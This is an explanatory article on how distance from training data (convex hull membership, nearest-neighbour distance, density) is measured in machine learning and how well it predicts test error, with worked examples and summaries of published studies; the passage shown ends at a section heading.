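# Distance from training data and test error: how it is measured and what it predicts

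## Training data, test error and the meanings of distance

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, such as photographs labelled with the animals in them or molecules with their measured solubility. These examples are its training data. Distance from training data is a number that measures how much a new input differs from them. People compute it because they expect a model to make larger mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and because they can compute it without knowing the right answer. For example, a chemist can compute the distance for a molecule that nobody has made yet, when there is no way to check the model's prediction. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) compare error estimates for chemical models. They consider equally low error across all of chemical space unrealistic for now, so chemists need some way to tell good predictions from bad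 ones.

### Training sets, test sets and error

To find out how a model does on new inputs, developers fit it to one part of their labelled examples, the training set, and test it on another part, the test set. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Success on the training set proves little about how a model will do on new inputs. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), describes an extreme case in which a classifier copies the label of the most similar training image. This classifier is always right on the training set because each image there is its own closest match.

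Test error is how wrong a model is on inputs it was not trained on. For a single example, it may be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, or, if the model predicts a quantity, the gap between the predicted and true values. Papers usually report the average over the test set, which doesn't show which inputs the model gets wrong. A model that is wrong 10% of the time may fail equally often on every kind of input, or it may always fail on one unusual kind and never on others. Distance is useful if it can distinguish these two cases, and checking this requires the error on each example.

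### The space and the measure

The first choice in measuring distance from training data is the space, the list of numbers that represents each input. Raw input space uses the data as the model receives them. For a CIFAR-10 image, that means 3,072 numbers, with three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. A descriptor is a hand-designed numerical summary, such as a molecular fingerprint, which records the chemical fragments in a molecule. Learned features, also called an embedding, are the activations of a trained network's internal layer, which the network computes before its output.

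The other choice is the measure, which compares one point in the space with all the training points. One measure is whether the point lies inside the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of the training points). Another is nearest-neighbour distance, the distance to the closest training example or the closest few. A third is a density score, which estimates how much training data lies around the point. Most measures can be used in most spaces, so two papers on "distance from training data" may measure very different things. *Uncertainty-aware machine learning to predict non-cancer human toxicity*, for instance, uses a chemical's mean Jaccard distance to its five nearest neighbours in the training data. To compute the Jaccard distance between two items, divide the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has, and subtract the result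 from one.

The distance between two examples depends on the space in which it is measured. Shifting a photograph of a cat sideways by a pixel or two leaves its content unchanged, but the original and shifted photographs can be far apart in pixel space. This is because pixel distance compares the two pictures position by position, and a position that showed whisker in the original may show fur after the shift.

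The ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two images can be smaller when a detail is removed than when it is moved. For example, a white whisker on black fur could be a strip of five pixels with the values 0, 0, 255, 0, 0. Shifting the whisker by one pixel gives 0, 0, 0, 255, 0. Two positions now differ by 255, so the distance from the original is √(255² + 255²), or about 361. Removing the whisker gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which differs from the original in only one position, so the distance is 255.

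The same is true of real images. Li and colleagues show their students a portrait with three altered copies, one shifted by a pixel, one tinted and one with parts blocked out, all at the same pixel distance from the original. Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, gave an earlier example of the problem, a handwritten 9 that is closer to a 4 than to another 9 with a different slant and line thickness. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured an average distance of 4,838 between pairs of CIFAR-10 training images and 701 between the closest pair. A distance of 701 corresponds to a typical difference of about 13, on a scale from 0 to 255, in each of an image's 3,072 colour values. If shifting a picture of a cat changes its colour values by that much, the shifted copy is as far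 from the original as the two closest training images are from each other.

A descriptor can fix this. If the descriptor is the number of white pixels, the original strip and the shifted strip both score 1, so the distance between them is 0, while the empty strip scores 0 and is at distance 1 from both. This descriptor suits a model that detects whether there is a whisker, but not one that locates the whisker, because the shift then changes the right answer. Using learned features relies on training to find a suitable descriptor. Training a network to name animals favours features that barely change when a cat moves within the image, but doesn't guarantee them.

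### Three claims about distance and error

"Error grows with distance" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

- Average error rises with distance: a large group of far inputs has a higher mean error than a large group of near ones.
- Distance ranks individual errors well: of two given inputs, the farther one usually has the larger error.
- Distance causes the error: collecting training examples closer to an input would make the model's prediction for it better.

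Errors can be larger on average for far inputs even when distance ranks individual errors poorly. In *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, a paper on testing uncertainty estimates in chemistry, Pernot (2022) proposes treating each error as a random draw from a distribution whose spread the score predicts. A wide distribution still yields plenty of small errors. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve around zero, and that the curve for far inputs is twice as wide as the curve for near ones. The average size of the error is then twice as large for far inputs, but a randomly chosen far input has a larger error than a randomly chosen near one only about 70% of the time. A perfect ranking would require what *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (2022) describes as an oracle, a score proportional to each actual error.

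Showing that distance causes error is harder still. For example, a model might do badly on photographs taken at night. These are rare in its training set, so they lie far from it, but they are also dark and grainy, which would make them difficult however many the developers collected. Plotting error against distance cannot separate these explanations. Researchers have to add night photographs to the training set, train the model again and measure its error on the same test images. Most studies only observe how error varies with distance. *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) found that the closer a test image of a handwritten digit lay to the training set, the more likely the network was to classify it correctly. This supports the claim about averages, but the distant digits may have been harder to classify because they were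 badly written.

### Four tools and a worked example

Suppose a model guesses people's ages from photographs. The table lists ten test photographs in order of their distance from the training data. The numbers are invented. A guess counts as wrong if it is off by seven years or more.

| Photograph | Distance | Error (years) | Rank of error | Squared gap between ranks | Wrong? | Share wrong up to this row |
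|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no | 0% |
| B | 3 | 7 | 7 | 25 | yes | 50% |
| C | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | no | 33% |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | no | 25% |
| E | 8 | 2 | 2 | 9 | no | 20% |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | 4 | yes | 33% |
| G | 11 | 4 | 4 | 9 | no | 29% |
| H | 14 | 10 | 9 | 1 | yes | 38% |
| I | 18 | 5 | 5 | 16 | no | 33% |
| J | 25 | 12 | 10 | 0 | yes | 40% |

An error curve tests the claim about averages by plotting average test error against distance, usually in bins of equal size. In the toy example, with two photographs to a bin, the average errors are 4, 4.5, 5.5, 7 and 8.5 years, rising at every step. The individual errors are much less orderly, and the second-closest photograph has a larger error than the second-farthest. Bonnasse-Gahot's curve for the digits has ten bins, each with 10% of the test images, and shows accuracy instead of error.

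Rank correlation brings that disorder out. Spearman's version replaces each distance and each error by its position in the sorted list and asks how well the positions agree. Without ties, the formula, as in *POINT²* (2025), a paper on predicting the properties of polymers, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between an example's two ranks and n the number of examples. The squared gaps in the table add up to 68, so ρ = 1 − 408/990, or about 0.59. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 no relation and −1 reversed order. Because only the order counts, squaring every distance or taking its logarithm changes nothing, which is convenient for a quantity that does not come in units of error. Real scores can do much worse than 0.59. In *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020), which compared many uncertainty scores on five sets of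 molecules, the correlation with the size of the error was occasionally negative.

For predictions that are either right or wrong, the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for errors. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random wrong prediction above a random right one, so random scores would average 0.5. The table has four wrong predictions and six right ones, which make 24 pairs. B is farther away than one right prediction, F than four, H than five and J than all six. Distance therefore ranks 16 of the 24 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.67. The result depends heavily on which misses count as wrong. If only misses of ten years or more did, H and J would be the only errors, and distance would rank 15 of 16 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.94.

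The risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as a user accepts predictions for the closest inputs and rejects the rest. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, define coverage as the share of inputs with an accepted prediction, and selective risk as the error rate among those. The last column of the table gives this curve. The error rate is 40% when the user accepts every prediction and 20% when the user accepts only the closest half. A random score would give a flat line at 40%, on average, and a perfect score would keep the error rate at zero until the user had accepted all six right guesses. For errors that are quantities, the equivalent is the sparsification plot, which shows the mean error as the user discards the highest-scoring examples. Here, discarding the five farthest photographs lowers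 the mean error from 5.9 years to 3.8.

Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it. In the example, this area is the mean of the last column, 0.30, compared with 0.40 for a random score and 0.11 for a perfect one. Nearly two thirds of the 0.30 comes from photograph B, because an error accepted early counts at every later step, and counts most when few predictions have been accepted. Traub and colleagues object to this weighting and propose dividing the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs rather than the number of accepted predictions, which would reduce B's share to half.

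The area also depends on both the quality of the score and the accuracy of the model. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) points out that a group of models that vote together is usually more accurate than a single model, so it can have a lower curve even if its score is no better at detecting errors. AUROC has the opposite problem, because it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. Comparing two distances on one fixed model avoids both problems.

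### Out-of-distribution, far and hard

Much of the literature on unfamiliar inputs uses the term out-of-distribution (OOD) for inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) distinguish four kinds of OOD data and warn that progress on one may not carry over to the others. Whether an input is OOD depends on where it came from, while its distance from the training data depends on the chosen space and measure, and its difficulty depends on a particular model's error.

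An input can be OOD and hard without being far from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network had no dog label, so it could not classify them correctly. But its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and their learned features overlapped. A distance in those features separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. An input can also be far without being OOD, because any large collection has rare members. A rare breed of cat may sit in a region with few training examples and still be easy to recognise as a cat. And a blurred picture that could be either a cat or a dog is hard to classify even if the training set has many blurred cats and dogs.

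These distinctions affect how one reads published results. The AUROC for the dogs measures how well a score separates two sources of data, not how well it detects the model's errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* with an imaginary classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. The classifier may well label an ape as an ape even if its breed is missing from the training data. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but not about whether the label is correct. Benchmarks for OOD detection grade a score on how well it identifies outliers, so it gets credit for rating an ordinary picture of a bear as an inlier even when the classifier has labelled the bear an ape.

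## Testing whether an input lies inside the convex hull of the training data

The convex hull test checks whether the training data surround an input. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the training points. Many researchers call a prediction interpolation if the input is inside the hull and extrapolation if it is outside, and they expect extrapolation to be less accurate. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the same definition but rejects the expectation that extrapolation will be less accurate.

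### Finding the weights

Nobody has to construct the hull to test one point. A test point z is inside if some weighted average of the training points x₁, …, xₙ equals it. The task is therefore to find weights w₁, …, wₙ such that

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ = z,

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1,

wᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The first line stands for one equation per feature. Together the three lines form a linear programme, a problem whose equations and inequalities are all linear. There is nothing to minimise, so any weights that meet the conditions will do. Standard software either finds such weights or proves that none exist.

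Without the condition that no weight is negative, the programme tests whether z lies in the affine hull, which is the whole line through two points, the whole plane through three points that are not on one line, and so on. When a dataset has more examples than features, the affine hull is usually the entire space, so every input would pass the test. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) reserves "extrapolation" for points in the affine hull but outside the convex hull, and proposes "hyperpolation" for points outside the affine hull.

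*Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) gives the programme without the condition that the weights be non-negative. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the paper reports results for many test points outside the hull, and a test of the affine hull would have found few.

If no suitable weights exist, some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) separates z from all the training points, so some weighted sum of the features is larger for z than for every training point. Anyone can check this by computing the sum for z and for each training point.

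The separating sum also shows how the input is unusual. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of a medical model trained on patients aged 25 to 60. A 70-year-old patient is outside the hull because of age alone. A 50-year-old Hispanic patient can also be outside it if all the Hispanic patients in the training data were younger. Checking one feature at a time would miss the second case. The paper recommends that AI models automatically log when they extrapolate.

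### Three points and a triangle

Suppose a model has three training points, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their convex hull is a triangle. The table shows whether each of three test points lies inside it.

| Test point | Weights on (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) | Inside? | Distance to the hull | Distance to the nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 1.9) | 0.05, 0.475, 0.475 | yes | 0 | 2.69 |
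| (4.2, 0) | −0.05, 1.05, 0 | no | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (2.2, 2.2) | −0.1, 0.55, 0.55 | no | 0.28 | 2.84 |

In this small example, only one set of weights satisfies the equations for each test point, so a point lies inside the convex hull only if none of its weights is negative. All three points would pass if negative weights were allowed. The vertical line through 4.1 on the horizontal axis separates (4.2, 0) from the training data.

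The test accepts (1.9, 1.9) and rejects (4.2, 0), although the accepted point is 13 times as far from its nearest training example. Which point has the larger error depends on the model and on what it has to learn. If the true values lie on a tilted plane, the model fits a plane, and the training values contain random noise, then the prediction is the sum of the three training values multiplied by the weights in the table. Its noise variance is the variance of one measurement times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 0.45 for (1.9, 1.9) and 1.1 for (4.2, 0), so the prediction is better at the point inside the hull. If the true values instead have a sharp peak in the middle of the triangle, the training values at the corners don't reflect the peak, and the model may be badly wrong at (1.9, 1.9) but nearly right at (4.2, 0).

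### Distance to the hull and its cost

A small change to the programme gives a distance instead of a yes or no. Keep the two conditions on the weights, and instead of requiring the weighted average to equal z, make it as close to z as possible:

minimise ‖w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − z‖².

This is a constrained least-squares problem. The minimum is zero if z is inside the hull. Otherwise, its square root is the distance from z to the closest point of the hull. This distance never exceeds the distance to the nearest training example, because every training example belongs to the hull. It can be much smaller, as for (2.2, 2.2), which lies just beyond the long side of the triangle but far from all three corners.

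Each training example adds one unknown weight, so the problem is slow to solve for large datasets. *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos, 2021) compares methods that approach the answer step by step. A typical method starts at the training point closest to z. At each step, it picks another training point that lies in the direction of z and moves in a straight line towards that point, stopping where the line comes closest to z. The number of operations per step is proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, that is about 47 million multiplications.

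A user who only wants to know whether z is inside the hull can often stop early. If the method reaches a point p in the hull such that every training point is closer to p than to z, then z is outside, because the hyperplane halfway between p and z separates z from the training data. In the triangle, the corner (4, 0) is such a point for (4.2, 0). The distance from z to p is at most twice the distance from z to the hull, so it also gives a rough estimate of that distance. For the 10,000 MNIST test images, the fastest method that Filippozzi and colleagues tried took about 12 minutes to test membership, while computing exact distances took almost 9 hours.

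Approximations can save much of this time. *Sparse Approximation via Generating Point Sets* (2015) proves that a mixture of few training points gives a good estimate. Keeping the error within a fraction ε of the training set's diameter (the largest distance between two of its points) requires on the order of 1/ε² points, regardless of the number of examples and features. Yousefzadeh's *A Sketching Method for Finding the Closest Point on a Convex Hull* (2021) offers another way to speed up the search on large datasets.

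### Error inside and outside the hull on tabular data

Barbiero and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison of errors inside and outside the hull, using 109 public classification datasets with purely numerical features. The datasets had from 47 to 44,819 examples and from 2 to 3,758 features. They divided each dataset into ten parts, tested on each part in turn after training on the other nine, and scored the test points inside and outside the training hull separately. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of examples assigned to a class that belong there with the share of examples in that class that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

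| Classifier | F1 on training data | F1 inside the hull | F1 outside the hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

All three classifiers did worse outside the hull, by 0.04 to 0.09, with standard errors of 0.01 or less. This supports the claim that average error is higher outside the hull, at least for ordinary numerical tables. But the choice of classifier mattered almost as much, changing the score by up to 0.06 both inside and outside the hull. The random forest did as well outside the hull as logistic regression did inside it.

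The gap between the averages may also have other explanations. A dataset with no test points inside the hull can contribute only to the outside average, so part of the gap may come from comparing different datasets. Points outside the hull also tend to be farther from the nearest training examples, and Barbiero and colleagues did not separate the effect of this distance from the effect of being outside the hull. They warn that a point outside the hull but close to known examples may be easier than a point inside it where examples are sparse. The points (4.2, 0) and (1.9, 1.9) are positioned this way.

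The share of test points inside the hull was higher in datasets that varied in most of the directions their features allowed, with a correlation of 0.81. When a dataset has more features than examples, the hull has fewer dimensions than the feature space, so a new point almost never lies on it.

### Why test images fall outside

A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in at least one direction, and each added feature adds new directions. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if the training set has more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d points. In 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

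The outcome is the same for real images, even though they are not evenly spread. In a 2021 study, Yousefzadeh found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set. Filippozzi and colleagues later repeated the MNIST test with their own methods and also found all 10,000 test images outside the hull.

The test images were a moderate distance outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 from the hull in pixel space, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. When Yousefzadeh moved a test image to the closest point of the hull, the object in the picture visibly changed. That point was usually a mixture of a few training images, 26 in one case. Shuffling the pixels of all the images made the distances to the hull orders of magnitude larger, which confirms that the real test images resemble the training images even though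 none is inside the hull.

Distance to the hull can therefore be informative even when membership is not. Yousefzadeh and Huang showed this in 2020 by computing a separate hull for each digit in MNIST and assigning each test image to the digit with the closest hull. They labelled over 98.5% of the test images correctly without training a network. Filippozzi and colleagues reached 98% in less than 10 minutes using approximate distances, while the exact version took more than 4 hours. Comparing distances to the hulls of different classes does not establish that a network makes more errors on images farther from the hull of the whole training set, and Yousefzadeh's 2021 study did not plot errors against that distance.

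### The hull in learned features

A network makes its final decision from learned features rather than pixels, so Balestriero and colleagues checked whether test images fall inside the training hull in those features. They used a ResNet-18, a common image network that turns each picture into 512 features. They selected 10, 20 or 30 of these features at random and measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull. They did this with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and with an untrained one. For comparison, they also used 512 random mixtures of the pixels.

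| Images | Features | Inside, 10 features | Inside, 20 features | Inside, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random pixel mixtures | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Untrained network | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixel mixtures | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Untrained network | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
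| ImageNet | Random pixel mixtures | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Untrained network | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

With 30 features from the trained network, almost no photographs were inside the hull. The exceptions in the last column are the digits in the trained network, where the share varied widely around 14%, and the random mixtures of the two collections of photographs. The shares for all 512 features cannot be higher, because if an image is a weighted average of training images in all 512 features, the same weights also work for any 30 of them.

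If every test image lies outside the hull, membership cannot distinguish the images a model gets wrong from those it gets right, so its AUROC for errors is exactly 0.5, whatever the model's accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues add that networks classify such images very well, so being outside the hull is not a sign of poor performance. This is a sound objection to using membership as a warning, but it does not apply to distance from the hull, which they did not measure. They also did not compare the errors on individual images.

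Yousefzadeh had obtained a similar result with a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10 itself. Although its last hidden layer has only 64 features, all the test images were still outside the hull. In a follow-up, *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) moved test images to the closest point of the hull in pixel space. The network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%, even though it was now interpolating by the usual definition. The comparison is a little unfair, because the moved images are mixtures in which the object has changed, but it does rule out the idea that a network is reliable throughout the hull of its training images.

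The same move in the 64 learned features left accuracy unchanged. No decision boundary (a border between regions with different predicted classes) lay between a test image and its closest point in the hull. An image that the network had misclassified therefore stayed misclassified after the move, so lying outside the hull cannot have caused the error.

Distance to the hull may still help find ambiguous images when combined with distance to the nearest decision boundary. For 78.3% of the test images, the hull was closer than the boundary. One of the remaining images, a bird between parallel wires, was 2.14 from the hull and 0.37 from the boundary. After Yousefzadeh erased the wires, it was 0.61 from the hull and 1.23 from the boundary. He proposed the difference between the two distances as an indicator of ambiguity and developed the idea in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns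 in Deep Learning* (2023). The 2022 evidence consists of such examples and earlier experiments in which people also found many of these images hard to classify. It does not include error rates at different values of the indicator.

### Compressing the features

Learned features with too many dimensions for the hull test can be compressed. Images may vary in only a few ways, such as the slant and thickness of a digit, even if a network describes them with hundreds of numbers. Balestriero and colleagues showed with artificial data that having few ways to vary isn't enough to make new points likely to fall inside the hull. They placed points along a single curve that bends through many dimensions, so one number could locate each point. The training set still had to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to keep new points inside the hull. This growth wasn't needed when the points lay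 in a flat, four-dimensional slice of the space. The likelihood of falling inside depends on the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the data, and for a bent curve that can be every dimension of the full space.

Bonnasse-Gahot therefore used a compression method that can straighten such curves. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then trained an autoencoder on the 128 activations of the last hidden layer. The autoencoder, a second network, compressed these activations to a few numbers and reconstructed them from those numbers. To check how much information this kept, he fed the reconstructed activations back into the original network. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. With two, four or eight numbers, almost all the test images were inside the hull of the training set, so membership was again nearly the same for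 every image.

With 16 numbers per image, about half the test images were inside the hull, so membership could be compared with distance. Bonnasse-Gahot used logistic regression to estimate the probability that the network classifies an image correctly from the image's distance to the nearest training example, whether it was inside the hull, and the interaction between the two. Over ten runs with the MNIST perceptrons (plain networks without the image-specific layers of a convolutional network), distance provided most of the predictive power. Images inside the hull were classified correctly more often in that case, but the effect of membership was not reliable across the other networks and datasets. Both inside and outside the hull, correctly classified images were closer to the training data on average than misclassified ones.

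Perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 did not follow the pattern for some of the distance measures. Bonnasse-Gahot points out that these networks classify poorly, and argues that closeness to the training data should help only when a network has learned good features. This explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result, and the experiment did not test it separately.

Whether a point is inside the hull also depends on how the data are represented, because a compression that bends space doesn't preserve hulls. For example, if two training points are at −1 and 1 on a line, a test point at 0 is inside their hull. If we describe each point t by the pair (t, t²), the training points become (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the test point becomes (0, 0), which is not on the segment between them. Bonnasse-Gahot's paper illustrates the same effect with two artificial neurons in place of the pair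 of numbers. He takes it as a reason to look at the compressed space. But it also means that we can infer little about the space in which the network makes its decision from an image being inside after compression, and that another autoencoder could put different images inside. Balestriero and colleagues made a similar point about plots. They used eight popular methods to draw the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of the others, but none of the plots preserved this.

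The experiment weakly supports the claim that networks interpolate. It more strongly supports the claim that distance predicts errors where membership in the convex hull does not. The relation between distance and accuracy also appeared in the original, uncompressed 128 activations.

### A repeat with atoms instead of images

In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about machine-learning potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Researchers in that field had often attributed good predictions to the training data enclosing the test data. These models use descriptors of each atom's surroundings with physical symmetries built in, so their test data might have been less likely than images to fall outside the convex hull.

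Zeni and colleagues reduced the descriptors to their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and counted the test points inside the hull as they added components. Every test point was inside with two components, but almost none were with 10 to 20. This happened both when they trained on liquid water and tested on 54 forms of ice, where extrapolation is expected, and with a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms that merely vibrated at different temperatures. For copper, nickel, germanium and silicon, a noticeable share of the test points stayed inside, but these were atomic surroundings identical to ones in the training set.

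They also measured how the error of a simple linear model changed with the number of components. The model reached its best accuracy only with enough components to put most test points outside the hull, so using just two to keep test points inside the hull would have made it less accurate. Zeni and colleagues conclude that hull membership gives no information about the accuracy of such models in high dimensions. The density of training data around a test point was more informative, with lower error on average where the data were denser. A later review, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025), still presents the hull as an intuitive first definition of the familiar region, but gives the same warning that it labels most points in high dimensions out-of-distribution.

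The image experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by the standards of 2026. Larger networks do not make the membership test more useful, since even fewer test points fall inside the hull when a network has more features. But the finding that distance explains errors better than membership is less secure, because it comes from a handful of small classifiers for digits and 32 × 32 photographs.

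### Where the hull remains useful

The hull is still useful in problems with few features, especially when a computer chooses the inputs. In constraint learning, an optimisation program searches for the input with the best predicted outcome, such as the strongest concrete mixture or the cheapest food basket that people will find palatable. The search tends to end where the model's predictions are too favourable, often far from the training data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) describes the common remedy of allowing only inputs inside the hull. The conditions on the weights are linear, so they are easy to include in the optimisation problem, although each training example adds a variable. Because this limit can be too restrictive, Maragno and colleagues proposed an enlarged hull that also includes inputs within a chosen distance of the original.

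*Identification of high-reliability regions of machine learning predictions in materials science* (2023) uses data points with known prediction errors to choose which points define the hull. It looks for a hull that contains as many accurately predicted points as possible and few badly predicted ones. The ordinary hull is drawn without regard to how well the model predicts inside it. This method corrects that, but it requires enough points with measured errors.

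Zhu and Burer extend the hull by adding the outcome as an extra coordinate. Suppose the measured values at the triangle's corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) are 10, 20 and 30. Averaging these values with the weights that produce (1.9, 1.9) from the corners gives 24.25. The point (1.9, 1.9) lies in the ordinary hull whatever the model predicts there, but with its prediction added it lies in the extended hull only if that prediction is 24.25. With more training points, many sets of weights can produce the same input, so the extended hull allows a range of predictions. On test problems with known true functions, the extended hull routinely led to solutions where the model's prediction was closer to the truth than it was with the ordinary hull or the other restrictions Zhu and Burer tried.

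## Distance to the nearest training examples

An input's nearest-neighbour distance is the smallest of its distances to the training examples. Finding it requires comparing the input with every training example once, which takes about as much work as a single step of the convex hull methods. In Bonnasse-Gahot's experiments, this distance also explained errors better than hull membership did for most networks.

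### The number of neighbours, the scale and the angle

The distance to the nearest training example can mislead if that example is stray or mislabelled. Suppose the five training examples closest to one test input are at distances 0.1, 5, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, and the five closest to another are at 2, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The first input has the smaller nearest distance, but only one close neighbour. The k-nearest distance is usually the mean distance to the k closest training examples. With k = 5 it is 4.24 for the first input and 2.2 for the second, so the order reverses. Some researchers use the distance to the kth neighbour alone. If k is too large, an input in the middle of a tight group can seem remote. With k = 20 and a group of eight training examples, twelve of the neighbours lie outside the group.

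Distance also depends on the units of the features. If a medical model uses age in years and height in metres, an age gap of ten years counts for far more than a height gap of 0.3 metres. If height is in millimetres instead, the same height gap is 300, and age hardly counts. A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data. This removes the effect of the units, but it gives an irrelevant feature as much weight as an important one.

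Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of the feature vectors. Cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, ignores length. For a test point at (3, 4) and training points at (4, 3) and (6, 8), the Euclidean distances are 1.41 and 5, so (4, 3) is the nearest neighbour. The cosine distances are 0.04 and 0, so (6, 8) is the nearest neighbour under that measure, because it points in the same direction as the test point. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) describes cosine as well suited to comparing texts by their embeddings, because a vector's length may reflect things unrelated to meaning, such as word frequency.

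If every vector is divided by its own length, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance doesn't matter, because the squared Euclidean distance is then exactly twice the cosine distance and both rank the neighbours in the same order. This normalisation helps if length is noise, but does harm if length helps identify unfamiliar inputs, for example if they tend to produce unusually short vectors.

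### Why distances become nearly equal in many dimensions

With many features, all training examples can be almost equally far from a test input. The squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature. If the d terms are independent, each with mean μ and standard deviation σ, their sum has mean dμ and standard deviation σ√d. Taking the square root gives a typical distance of about √(dμ) and a standard deviation of about σ/(2√μ), which does not depend on d. The standard deviation as a fraction of the typical distance is therefore about

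σ / (2μ√d),

which shrinks towards zero as features are added. Lopez Fune derives this result and a similar one for cosine. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors centred on zero is typically about 1/√d, so in many dimensions almost every pair is nearly at right angles.

For features that follow a standard bell curve, the squared difference between two examples on one feature has a mean μ of 2 and a standard deviation σ of about 2.83. In 300 dimensions, the typical distance between examples is 24.5, with a standard deviation of 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, a 2025 paper on language models, shows this narrow spread with 10,000 simulated distances. In 300 dimensions, most of them are around 25 and none is below 20. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which training example is nearest. The same paper also describes hubs,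 which are examples that become the nearest neighbours of many inputs without being close to them in any meaningful sense.

In the classic paper on this effect, *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues proved that the ratio of the farthest to the nearest distance approaches 1 whenever the relative spread of the distances goes to zero, even if the features are correlated. They also simulated a million evenly spread points. The farthest point was about ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20 dimensions. *What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* points out that the theorem concerns the gap between the two distances relative to the nearest distance, so the absolute gap need not vanish.

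The theorem concerns distances from one test input to many training examples, while predicting errors requires comparing the nearest distances of different test inputs. If all the inputs come from the same distribution with many independent features, these nearest distances are also similar. But a shift that affects every feature becomes easier to detect as the number of features grows. In the 300-dimensional example, moving a group of test inputs by one standard deviation in every feature raises their typical distance to a training example from 24.5 to 30, far more than the usual variation of 1. In one dimension, the same shift would be hard to distinguish from the usual variation.

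Real features are rarely independent, and their dependence can preserve contrast. When Beyer and colleagues generated points in up to 100 dimensions from two random numbers each, the distances behaved like two-dimensional ones. Contrast also survives when the data form tight clusters and the test input falls inside one of them. Beyer and colleagues also tested a real collection of about 13,500 images, described with 64 colour features, and found low contrast for some queries. For 15% of the queries, at least half the collection was at most three times as far from the query as the nearest image. The share of such queries rose to 50% when the comparison used the tenth nearest image, so a larger k reduced the contrast.

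The relevant dimension is therefore the intrinsic one, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method called TwoNN, which estimates it from the ratio between the distances to a point's second and first nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the median ratio is about 2^(1/d), so the second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 7% farther in ten.

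### A limit on the error
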